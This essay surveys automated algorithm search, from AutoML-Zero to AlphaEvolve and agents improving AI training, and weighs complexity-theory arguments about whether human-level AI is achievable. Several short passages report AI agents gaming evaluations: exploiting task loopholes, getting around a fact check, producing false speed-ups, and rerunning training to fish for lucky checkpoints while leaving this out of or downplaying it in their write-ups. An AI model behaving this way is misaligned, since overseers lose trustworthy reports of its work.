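In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues at Google (2020) searched for complete learning algorithms built from basic mathematics. Each candidate program has one part that sets up the memory, one that makes a prediction, and one that then updates the memory using the right answer. The instructions come from a list of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The list leaves out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

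To test a candidate, the system trained it on a small task and measured its error on new examples. Most tasks were to tell apart two kinds of object in tiny pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection. The researchers compressed each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, which let one processor core test 2,000 to 10,000 candidates a second.

The first experiment measured how rare good programs are by generating programs at random. For the easiest task, fitting a weighted sum to data, the programs had a fixed length and could use only the operations in a known solution. Even so, only about one in ten million beat a standard hand-written method. For other simple tasks, the share was as low as one in 10^12. A blind search would therefore need about 2^23 trials for the easiest task and up to about 2^40 for the others.

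The evolutionary search keeps a population of programs. At each step it picks a few at random, copies the best, makes a random change to the copy, and removes the oldest program. On the easiest task it was five times as efficient as random search, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. On data generated by a small neural network, evolution found a solution but random search did not.

The program that evolution produced depended on how many tasks the test included. With a single task, the program had the correct weights written into it. A short exam has the same weakness in Levin search. With up to 100 tasks, each requiring different weights, stored weights no longer worked, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights by gradient descent, including backpropagation, the calculation researchers use to train neural networks.

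The main experiments started from empty programs and allowed nearly all the operations. Each run used 10,000 processes and generally lasted five days, which at the speeds above comes to between 9 and 43 trillion candidates. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting algorithm beat a simple hand-designed neural network on new pairs of objects. After tuning, the best one classified 84.1 per cent of full-sized pictures correctly, compared with 82.2 per cent for the hand-designed network and 77.7 per cent for a linear method.

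The best algorithm contained several techniques that researchers already used, such as rescaling the gradient to a fixed length. Evolution also adapted its algorithms to the length of training. All 30 repeats with short training produced an algorithm whose learning steps shrank over time, compared with only 3 of 30 when training was ten times as long.

Real and colleagues credit the success to stepping stones, small discoveries that each raise the score on their own. Evolution would have been little better than random search if learning algorithms, like parity functions, had no such stepping stones.

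This is good evidence that mutation and selection can find a working learning algorithm without starting from one. But the algorithms were only slightly better than a very simple network. The language had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. People also chose the operations and tuned the final programs.

Later searches have mostly started from something that already works. In 2023 a Google team that included some of the same researchers evolved a training rule called Lion from a widely used one. Since then, many researchers have replaced random changes with ones written by language models.

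### From enumeration to learned proposals on ARC

The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, show this shift particularly well because researchers have tried both approaches on them. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. If we write the rule as a program, a computer can test it almost instantly by running it on the example grids.

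According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on a later competition, brute-force program search dominated the first contest in 2020. The winning entry solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. These searches used languages that people had designed for the puzzles, with operations such as cropping a grid to its largest object. A rule that would be long in an ordinary programming language could therefore take only a few operations. Schmidhuber had helped OOPS in much the same way by giving it an instruction for moving a disk.

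Even with a well-chosen language, the search soon becomes too large. With 150 operations, there are about 500 million sequences of four, which a computer can easily test, but about 6 × 10^21 sequences of ten.

By late 2024, some systems used language models to write the candidate programs. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle and correct the most promising failures. Yet *ARC Prize 2024* found that these systems did not clearly beat brute-force search. Both approaches scored in the 40 per cent range with similar computing budgets. The systems with language models needed far fewer candidates, but each took far more computation to produce.

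Language models pulled ahead over the next year or so. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) identifies the main advance as the refinement loop, which repeatedly makes small improvements to a program or model using feedback on its mistakes. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey published in March, gives results for the best public system at that time, which had several companies' language models write programs and used an evaluator to choose among their answers. The table also includes a second, harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2.

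| Date | Source of candidate programs | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Enumeration | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% | not reported |
| Late 2024 | Enumeration, or language models | ARC-AGI-1 | 40% range for both | similar for both |
| March 2026 | Several language models | ARC-AGI-1 | 94.5% | $11.40 |
| March 2026 | Several language models | ARC-AGI-2 | 72.9% | $38.90 |

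Enumeration could not have produced the recent gains at these prices. If a processor core costs five cents an hour and tests 10,000 programs a second, $38.90 buys a blind search of about 28 billion programs. With 150 operations in the language, that covers every sequence of four but not every sequence of five. Nearly all of the improvement since 2024 must therefore come from proposing better programs and making better use of feedback.

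The language models that make those proposals took a great deal of computing to train, which the cost per puzzle doesn't include. Some developers also train models specifically for these puzzles. NVARC, which won the 2025 competition with 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, generated 103,000 practice puzzles by combining ideas from existing ones.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. Newer ARC tests are interactive, so the solver has to discover the rules by acting. *Evaluations and Measurement* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public version of one such test with the official software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. With software that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

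### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Google DeepMind has used the same combination of language models and automatic tests to look for new algorithms. Its FunSearch system appeared in *Nature* in January 2024, and a more general system, AlphaEvolve, followed in 2025.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to calculations on encrypted data and explains how the system works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that can score any program. AlphaEvolve puts some of the programs found so far into a prompt, and language models write changes to them. The system then runs the new programs and adds the best correct ones to its collection. It keeps some variety in the collection, for example in program length, so that one early success doesn't dominate the search.

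FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use much the same loop as AutoML-Zero, except that a language model makes the changes. Random changes usually break a program, but a language model can suggest changes that have worked in similar code. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch used millions. That reduction of about a thousandfold is equivalent to ten bits, roughly as much as OOPS gained from its easier tasks.

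AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, reports that it has also been used to schedule work in data centres, design circuits and speed up code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that other researchers used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the shortest tour through a set of points.

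The approach works without Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks and performed well with openly available language models.

People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what to specify only after seeing the search's results. Writing the evaluator can itself be a research project, even though the evaluator runs quickly once written.

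A faulty evaluator also misdirects the search. The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI teach itself?"), argues that the quality of the automatic check limits how far systems can improve AI. Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Current systems instead make the change, run the result and score it, which is far more practical but lets errors through.

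One of the article's examples is AIDE², a system that the start-up Weco announced in July 2026. An AI agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and the result beat a version that human engineers had worked on for two years. But the search also produced speed-ups that weren't real. An agent in another system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, found a way around a check for made-up statements. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 concludes that hidden tests and private scoring prevent cheating better than instructions do.

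### Searching for better ways to train models

AI agents can now also search for ways to improve other models. PostTrainBench, a benchmark introduced in March 2026, gives an agent an openly available language model and measures how much the agent can improve it through further training. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best score rose from 9.9 per cent in September 2025 to 44.7 per cent in August 2026. The leading system, Locus, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 34.1 per cent without Locus's software. With more computing power, Locus trained models that, taken together, did better on the benchmark's tasks than the original developers' own trained version.

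A smaller test, described in the blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, uses the CIFAR-10 pictures again. Agents had to change a neural network so that a single chip could train it to 94 per cent accuracy as quickly as possible. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record, but it also exploited loopholes in the task.

In these tests, an agent can do well by combining and adjusting published methods. To test whether agents could invent a method, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison, Epoch used a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither agent had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

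GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement on a generous count, but it also made training slower. When Epoch compared the methods after equal training time and counted only the legitimate part of the gain, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from techniques the model had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

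Both agents used random variation to make their results look better, by repeating almost identical training runs. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores will always overestimate its result to some extent, so the final choice needs to be tested again on new data.

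Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better, but fell short of the published result. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Epoch gave it the paper. Part of the difficulty must therefore be in carrying out an idea rather than coming up with it. The experiment covers only one invention, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how well agents do research.

Results are similar when people judge the work instead of an automatic score. MINT Research describes evaluations by CRUX, a project at Princeton, in which agents worked on research questions and the original researchers graded the resulting papers and rejected them.

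### What the successful searches have in common

The searches that worked could run enough tests to make up for how rarely their candidates succeeded. If one proposal in 2^b is good enough, a search needs about 2^b tests. A search can keep the total compute manageable by looking for short programs, using less compute per test, or improving its proposals so that b is smaller.

The Busy Beaver proof had only about 2^27 machines left to settle, and a brief run settled almost 97 per cent of them. AutoML-Zero could run between 2^43 and 2^45 tests because each took less than a thousandth of a second, and it found programs that blind search would have missed by building on partly successful ones. The early ARC programs were short because people had designed a language suited to the tasks. AlphaEvolve can succeed with a few thousand tests (about 2^12) because its language models have already learned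 a great deal about which programs work.

Epoch's agents could test far fewer candidates. If one training run takes 30 hours of GPU time, 3,000 hours allows only 100 runs, which is less than 2^7. Nearly all of the search's guidance then has to come from the proposals, and the proposals weren't good enough. A search for a generally intelligent agent would be even more constrained, because testing a single candidate properly could take years.

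## Whether the hardness theorems rule out human-level AI

If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can learn every small circuit. This counts heavily against answering yes to the strong form of the question, and some researchers think such theorems settle the weak form too. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most developed argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where they say they have proved that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. Their theorem covers every way of learning from data, so if it applied to human cognition, both blind and guided search would fail.

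### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like program from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both encoded as strings of bits. Ingenia can draw error-free examples from a distribution D and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human cognition is a computation, and that it may be a fast one, so a suitable program exists.

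They call Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. Given a length limit K and a way of sampling from D, the method must find a program A of at most K bits for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a random situation of up to n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be suitable, so the program only has to beat random choice by ε. The method may fail most of the time, as long as it succeeds with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

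This is a very low standard. Suppose n is 1,000 and four of 1,024 possible behaviours suit each situation. Choosing at random would then be right 0.39 per cent of the time. If d is 1, a program would need to be right only 0.49 per cent of the time, and Ingenia would need to find such a program in only one of every thousand attempts.

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives a number k and can sample n-bit inputs, each with a one-bit label. It also has a promise that one of two cases holds:

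- Some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly.
- No program of at most k bits is right with probability above 1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

If n is 1,000 and c is one half, the margin in the second case is about three in ten billion. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which case holds is NP-hard.

Now suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. It would give us a fast procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance:

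1. Treat the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, set K equal to k, and run the method many times.
2. Test each resulting program on new samples and keep the most accurate one.
3. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists and each run has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is about 4 in 100,000. If no program of k bits beats chance, the method can't produce one that does. Repeated runs would therefore distinguish these two cases quickly, which is an NP-hard problem. So unless computers can solve all NP problems quickly with the help of random choices, no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

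The reasoning resembles Valiant's way of turning a learner into a code-breaker, but it relies on the length limit rather than on the assumption that one-way functions exist. In the second case, a program longer than k bits might still predict the labels well, and a method allowed to return it would make the procedure give the wrong answer. As stated, the theorem therefore covers only methods that keep within a given length, a restriction that the cryptographic proofs don't have and that engineers can often avoid by adding memory.

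Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They say the same about whole capacities such as language or reasoning. They argue that building the capacities separately wouldn't help, because engineers who could quickly build and combine the parts would have a fast method for building the whole. On this view, systems that seem human-like are "decoys" that stricter tests will expose.

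### Where the proof leaves human behaviour behind

D is informally described as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it comes from an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not have anything to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this mismatch as the central flaw. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Human chess moves, for example, nearly always follow the rules. A method could therefore learn what people do and still fail on the distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, and the proof would then produce no contradiction.

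Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof still applies, because it requires only that a computer can sample efficiently from the distribution D. It would therefore show that learning to label ImageNet is intractable, although neural networks have done this since 2012. It would even show that a computer can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The mistake is like inferring that a particular SAT formula is hard to solve because SAT is NP-complete. A computer can quickly solve any formula in which each condition has only two alternatives.

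AI-by-Learning sets such a low standard for success that a very simple program can meet it. Suppose each situation is a typed question and each behaviour is a reply of up to 100 characters. A random reply is hardly ever suitable, because almost all strings of that length are gibberish, but people might answer "I don't know" to a great many questions. A program that always prints those words therefore passes. This makes AI-by-Learning, as defined, trivial for actual human behaviour, so the theorem can't be about human behaviour. Existing systems also meet the standard easily, although van Rooij and colleagues say that such systems must fail it. A higher standard would define success better, but it wouldn't repair the proof, because D would still be arbitrary.

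Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, since real engineers have worse data than Ingenia. Guerzhoy replies that better data makes Ingenia's task easier, but the model also makes it harder by requiring a method that works for every distribution. The difficulty of Ingenia's task therefore doesn't set a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one.

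The argument could still hold if no efficient method can learn some part of human behaviour. People with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm, including encryption with a secret key. Guerzhoy answers that if the data include what people write down along the way, learning may become much easier, as it does for parity. The task becomes unnatural if the data leave out the working and the key. Neither a learner nor another person could predict the output of a one-time pad, a cipher whose secret key is random and as long as the message. Many of the algorithms people follow are also available as computer code, which a learner can read instead of inferring the method from its results.

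Even if part of the task were unlearnable, that wouldn't be enough to prove the theorem. A program that failed completely on encrypted messages could still beat chance overall by doing well on everything else.

Van Rooij and colleagues are right to object when people treat human-level AI as inevitable because cognition is a computation. Showing that the right program exists doesn't show that anyone can find it with a reasonable amount of time and computing power. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable, and doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. But van Rooij and colleagues go too far when they demand a provably efficient procedure from anyone who predicts success, because engineers often have good reason to expect something to work without a proof that it will.

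### The debate in 2026

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original article. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they propose. Some are claims that no computer can produce human-level language, or that doing so would take too long. Others are claims that the networks can't represent the necessary processes, or that language isn't a computation at all. A surprising number are claims that a good program exists and runs fast, but that models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy puts the argument from Ingenia in this last group. To prove such a claim about human language, someone would first have to describe it precisely enough to reason about it mathematically.

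The 2026 paper also argues from our existence. If physical processes produced people, and producing such beings is intractable if P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks doubting P ≠ NP is more reasonable.

A third possibility is that the computation needed to produce ever more capable beings grows exponentially, but evolution had enough to reach human-level intelligence, which is a fixed target. The existence of people is therefore little reason to believe that P = NP.

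In a later article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, Van Rooij and Guest warn psychologists against replacing human participants with AI systems and argue again that no system built within months or years can have people's general abilities. *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's announcement of the article, quotes the warning that such research "will never be an adequate substitute for understanding and replicating human thought". The advice may well be sound without the theorem, because a model can be very capable and still differ from people in ways that matter to a psychologist.

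### Whether hard functions turn up in ordinary life

A hardness theorem about all small circuits doesn't settle whether the particular functions people deal with are hard to learn. Goldberg and colleagues note that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms. Scott Aaronson similarly writes in the lecture notes *PHYS771 Lecture 15* that we have to give up on solving these learning problems in general and look at special cases. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Umesh Vazirani, in which a baby learns to recognise chairs. Rules such as "a chair has four legs" may fail in a gallery of modern art, but a learner only has to do well on the examples it is likely to meet.

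The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the case at greater length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a reply to writers who infer from complexity theory that AI will never be much more capable than people. Problems that are hard in the worst case are often easy in practice. For example, software routinely solves large SAT problems to check the security of other programs. An algorithm can also exploit special features of its inputs. Sorting n items only by comparing them takes at least about n log n steps, but a method designed for whole numbers of limited size takes a number of steps proportional to n. Engineers can sometimes change the problem instead, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor to guide a robot that sees poorly.

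Gwern also points out a contradiction in one version of the pessimistic argument. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued that people will always have work that machines can't do because some problems are computationally hard, but he also mentioned that machines had already mastered chess and Go, which are hard in the same sense.

This objection works well against van Rooij and colleagues, whose proof relies on worst cases. In the cryptographic results, a pseudorandom function is hard to learn for nearly every key, so the hard cases aren't rare within that class. Anyone raising the objection against these results has to argue that ordinary tasks seldom involve such functions.

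That is plausible, but hard functions could arise without anyone designing them. Some rules that seem hard to learn are very simple, such as those that depend on ten bits out of a thousand. A disease could likewise depend on an odd combination of ten genes. AES becomes secure by repeating a simple scrambling step ten times, and many natural processes repeat simple steps far more often than that. Predicting a month's weather would be harder if forecasters knew only the starting conditions and couldn't measure the atmosphere along the way.

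Opponents also create hard cases. In one of Gwern's examples, the popular sorting method Quicksort is fast on typical lists but takes about n² steps on a list of n items that an attacker has prepared. Fraudsters, competitors and enemy generals also try to create situations that others will misjudge. So ordinary life probably contains some functions that no efficient learner could master. These functions threaten the weak form only if people can master them.

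### People can't learn the hard functions either

If one-way functions exist, and if brains can do no more than efficient computers, people can't learn pseudorandom functions. Nobody can work out a modern cipher's key from examples, and we don't regard this as a failure of intelligence. Aaronson, quoted by Gwern, observes that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains as much as computers. To outdo us, machines would only need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones we got from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

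A human-level program therefore doesn't have to learn everything, but this doesn't show that anyone can find such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues explicitly allow that human cognition could be fast to run but hard to discover. Pseudorandom functions have both properties, and the program behind human behaviour could in principle be just as hard to find.

Childhood is good evidence that most of what human-level intelligence requires can be learned without an infeasible search. Children learn a language, and later a trade, largely by observing and practising with other people. So a learner that starts with what a human infant has can acquire these skills within a few decades, from data that other people produce in ordinary life. Only the starting point could be very hard to find. Evolution produced one, and engineers may be able to use a different one that is easier to find.

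### Whether approximate success is enough

Many problems become much easier if a nearly perfect answer will do. Gwern mentions that by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible tour. The largest tour problem solved exactly had only 85,900 cities.

Van Rooij and colleagues warn that any AI system will be wrong in exponentially many situations, but this could be true even of an excellent system. About 10^301 situations can be described in 1,000 bits, so a system that got one in a trillion of them wrong would be wrong in about 10^289 situations. How good the system is depends on how often it meets those situations and how serious its mistakes are.

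Approximation doesn't always help. No efficient learner can reach even 51 per cent accuracy on a pseudorandom function. Small errors also add up in long tasks. A program that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. People make mistakes at least that often in many kinds of work, but they still finish because they notice and correct them. A program would need to do the same, so the ability to check its own work may matter more than a small gain in accuracy at each step.

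### Whether we can pay the cost

Complexity theory describes how running times grow and ignores constant factors. An algorithm that takes 1.01^n steps is exponential, but is faster than one that takes n³ steps until n reaches about 2,300. The computer scientist Alan Perlis joked that for every polynomial-time algorithm there was an exponential one he would rather run. Gwern adds that specialised chips and careful programming can make a computation many times faster, and that a capable agent can obtain more computers.

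For blind search, this is the weakest of the objections, because each doubling of computing power extends the search to programs only one bit longer. Extra computing power helps much more once good guidance has removed most of the exponential search time, which is how developers of language models use it. The objection therefore shows that a problem called "intractable" may still be solvable in practice, but it gives no reason to expect brute force to succeed on its own. Hardness can matter at ordinary problem sizes, as it does for AES with its 128-bit keys.

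### Treating hidden structure as chance

These objections explain why a learner may not need to master everything, but not how a model can learn from data containing structure it will never find. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) suggests that models do this by giving probabilities instead of definite answers, which lets them treat structure that is too complex to work out as random.

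Data can be easy to generate even when their probabilities are hard to calculate. A program can easily choose two large primes and print their product, followed by the primes themselves. But to give the right probabilities for what comes after the product, a predictor would have to factor it. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so it can represent only distributions whose probabilities are feasible to calculate. The processes that produce data in the world may not have this limit.

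Suppose an efficient model predicts the n-bit strings that a pseudorandom generator produces at least as well as a fair coin would. Fortnow proves that the model must then be almost identical to the fair coin, so no efficient model can do noticeably better.

The proof compares the model's log loss on a string x with the coin's, which is always n bits:

f(x) = log(1/μ(x)) − n,

where μ(x) is the probability that the model gives to x. On the generator's output, the average of f is zero or less, because the model does at least as well as the coin. A computer can calculate f quickly, and no efficient test can distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. The average of f on real coin tosses must therefore be almost the same, so it can be at most slightly above zero. But that average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the coin and the model, which is never negative and is zero only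 when the two are identical. The model must therefore be very close to the coin. (The proof also assumes that the model never gives any string an extremely small probability. Neural networks normally satisfy this because of how their last layer turns scores into probabilities.)

If a generator turns a 128-bit key into a million bits, even the best efficient model of the output has an error of nearly a million bits relative to the truth. People likewise treat a stranger's telephone number as random digits, even if the telephone company assigned it by a rule.

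This matters for the weak form because a model that fails to find one kind of structure can still find others. When a document contains an encrypted paragraph, a model can predict random characters there and ordinary English everywhere else. Fortnow compares this to the internet, which works well partly because its protocols don't guarantee that every message will arrive.

The theorem describes the best efficient model, but not whether training would find it. Fortnow gives an example in which it wouldn't. Suppose the data consist of AES ciphertexts, all encrypted with the same key and each followed by its original message. A model with the key stored in its weights would predict every message perfectly, so a small and fast model exists. But an efficient learner that could find this model from the data would break AES.

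Fortnow's account explains how a model can be useful without universal learning, but it does not explain why training finds so much of the structure in language and mathematics. Fortnow calls this account a first step towards understanding "Optiland", a world that gets many of the expected benefits of P = NP while cryptography remains secure.

### What current systems show

The most direct evidence on the weak form comes from the AI systems of late 2026. It includes the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the proof of VP ≠ VNP, the new lattice algorithm and the code that Weco's agent rewrote. None of these systems came with a guarantee that it could learn every task in some broad class. Their developers trained them on human text and on problems with checkable answers, then found out what they could do.

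Benchmark scores alone would be weaker evidence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that prominent benchmarks are unreliable because test questions leak into the training data, some tests are badly constructed, and developers aim for high scores. These concerns are reasonable for a fixed set of questions, but they don't apply to a new proof of an open theorem, which no training data could have contained and which mathematicians or a proof-checking program can verify.

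Landgrebe and Smith also make an impossibility argument that doesn't use the hardness theorems. They maintain that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that no achievable model can cope with open-ended environments that are "non-ergodic", meaning roughly that even long observation doesn't reveal how they will behave in future. But people live in such environments without being able to predict them well, so a program could match a person's performance while predicting just as badly. Ruling this out would require showing that people succeed by means that no computer could reproduce. Landgrebe and Smith do dispute the principle that computers can simulate any physical process, but doubts about that principle don't show that human abilities depend on an exception to it.

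The recent results also count against the forecast by van Rooij and colleagues that rigorous testing would keep exposing AI systems as poor imitations. A proof that a computer has checked line by line has passed about as rigorous a test as there is. They could fairly reply that proving theorems isn't the same as behaving like a person, and that a model may find a proof in a way no person would. But their claim covers human-level as well as human-like systems, and the weak form of the question asks only about ability. A learner that can check its answers doesn't have to imitate anyone, so it can go beyond the behaviour in its training data.

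The evidence doesn't yet establish the weak form. Mathematics and programming are unusually favourable subjects, because a system can test many attempts and learn from the results. Many jobs give slower and less reliable feedback, and Epoch AI's agents did poorly when they could run relatively few tests. The systems also learned from human work, so we can infer almost nothing from their success about a search that starts from an empty program.

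None of this bears on the strong form. Proving VP ≠ VNP takes great mathematical ability, but that ability doesn't help a system predict a pseudorandom function whose key it has never seen.

Breaking a particular cipher doesn't change this either, because other candidates for one-way functions remain. The strong form would look more plausible if a single method could break many unrelated candidates, especially if it worked from examples alone. The attacks published so far are much more specialised.
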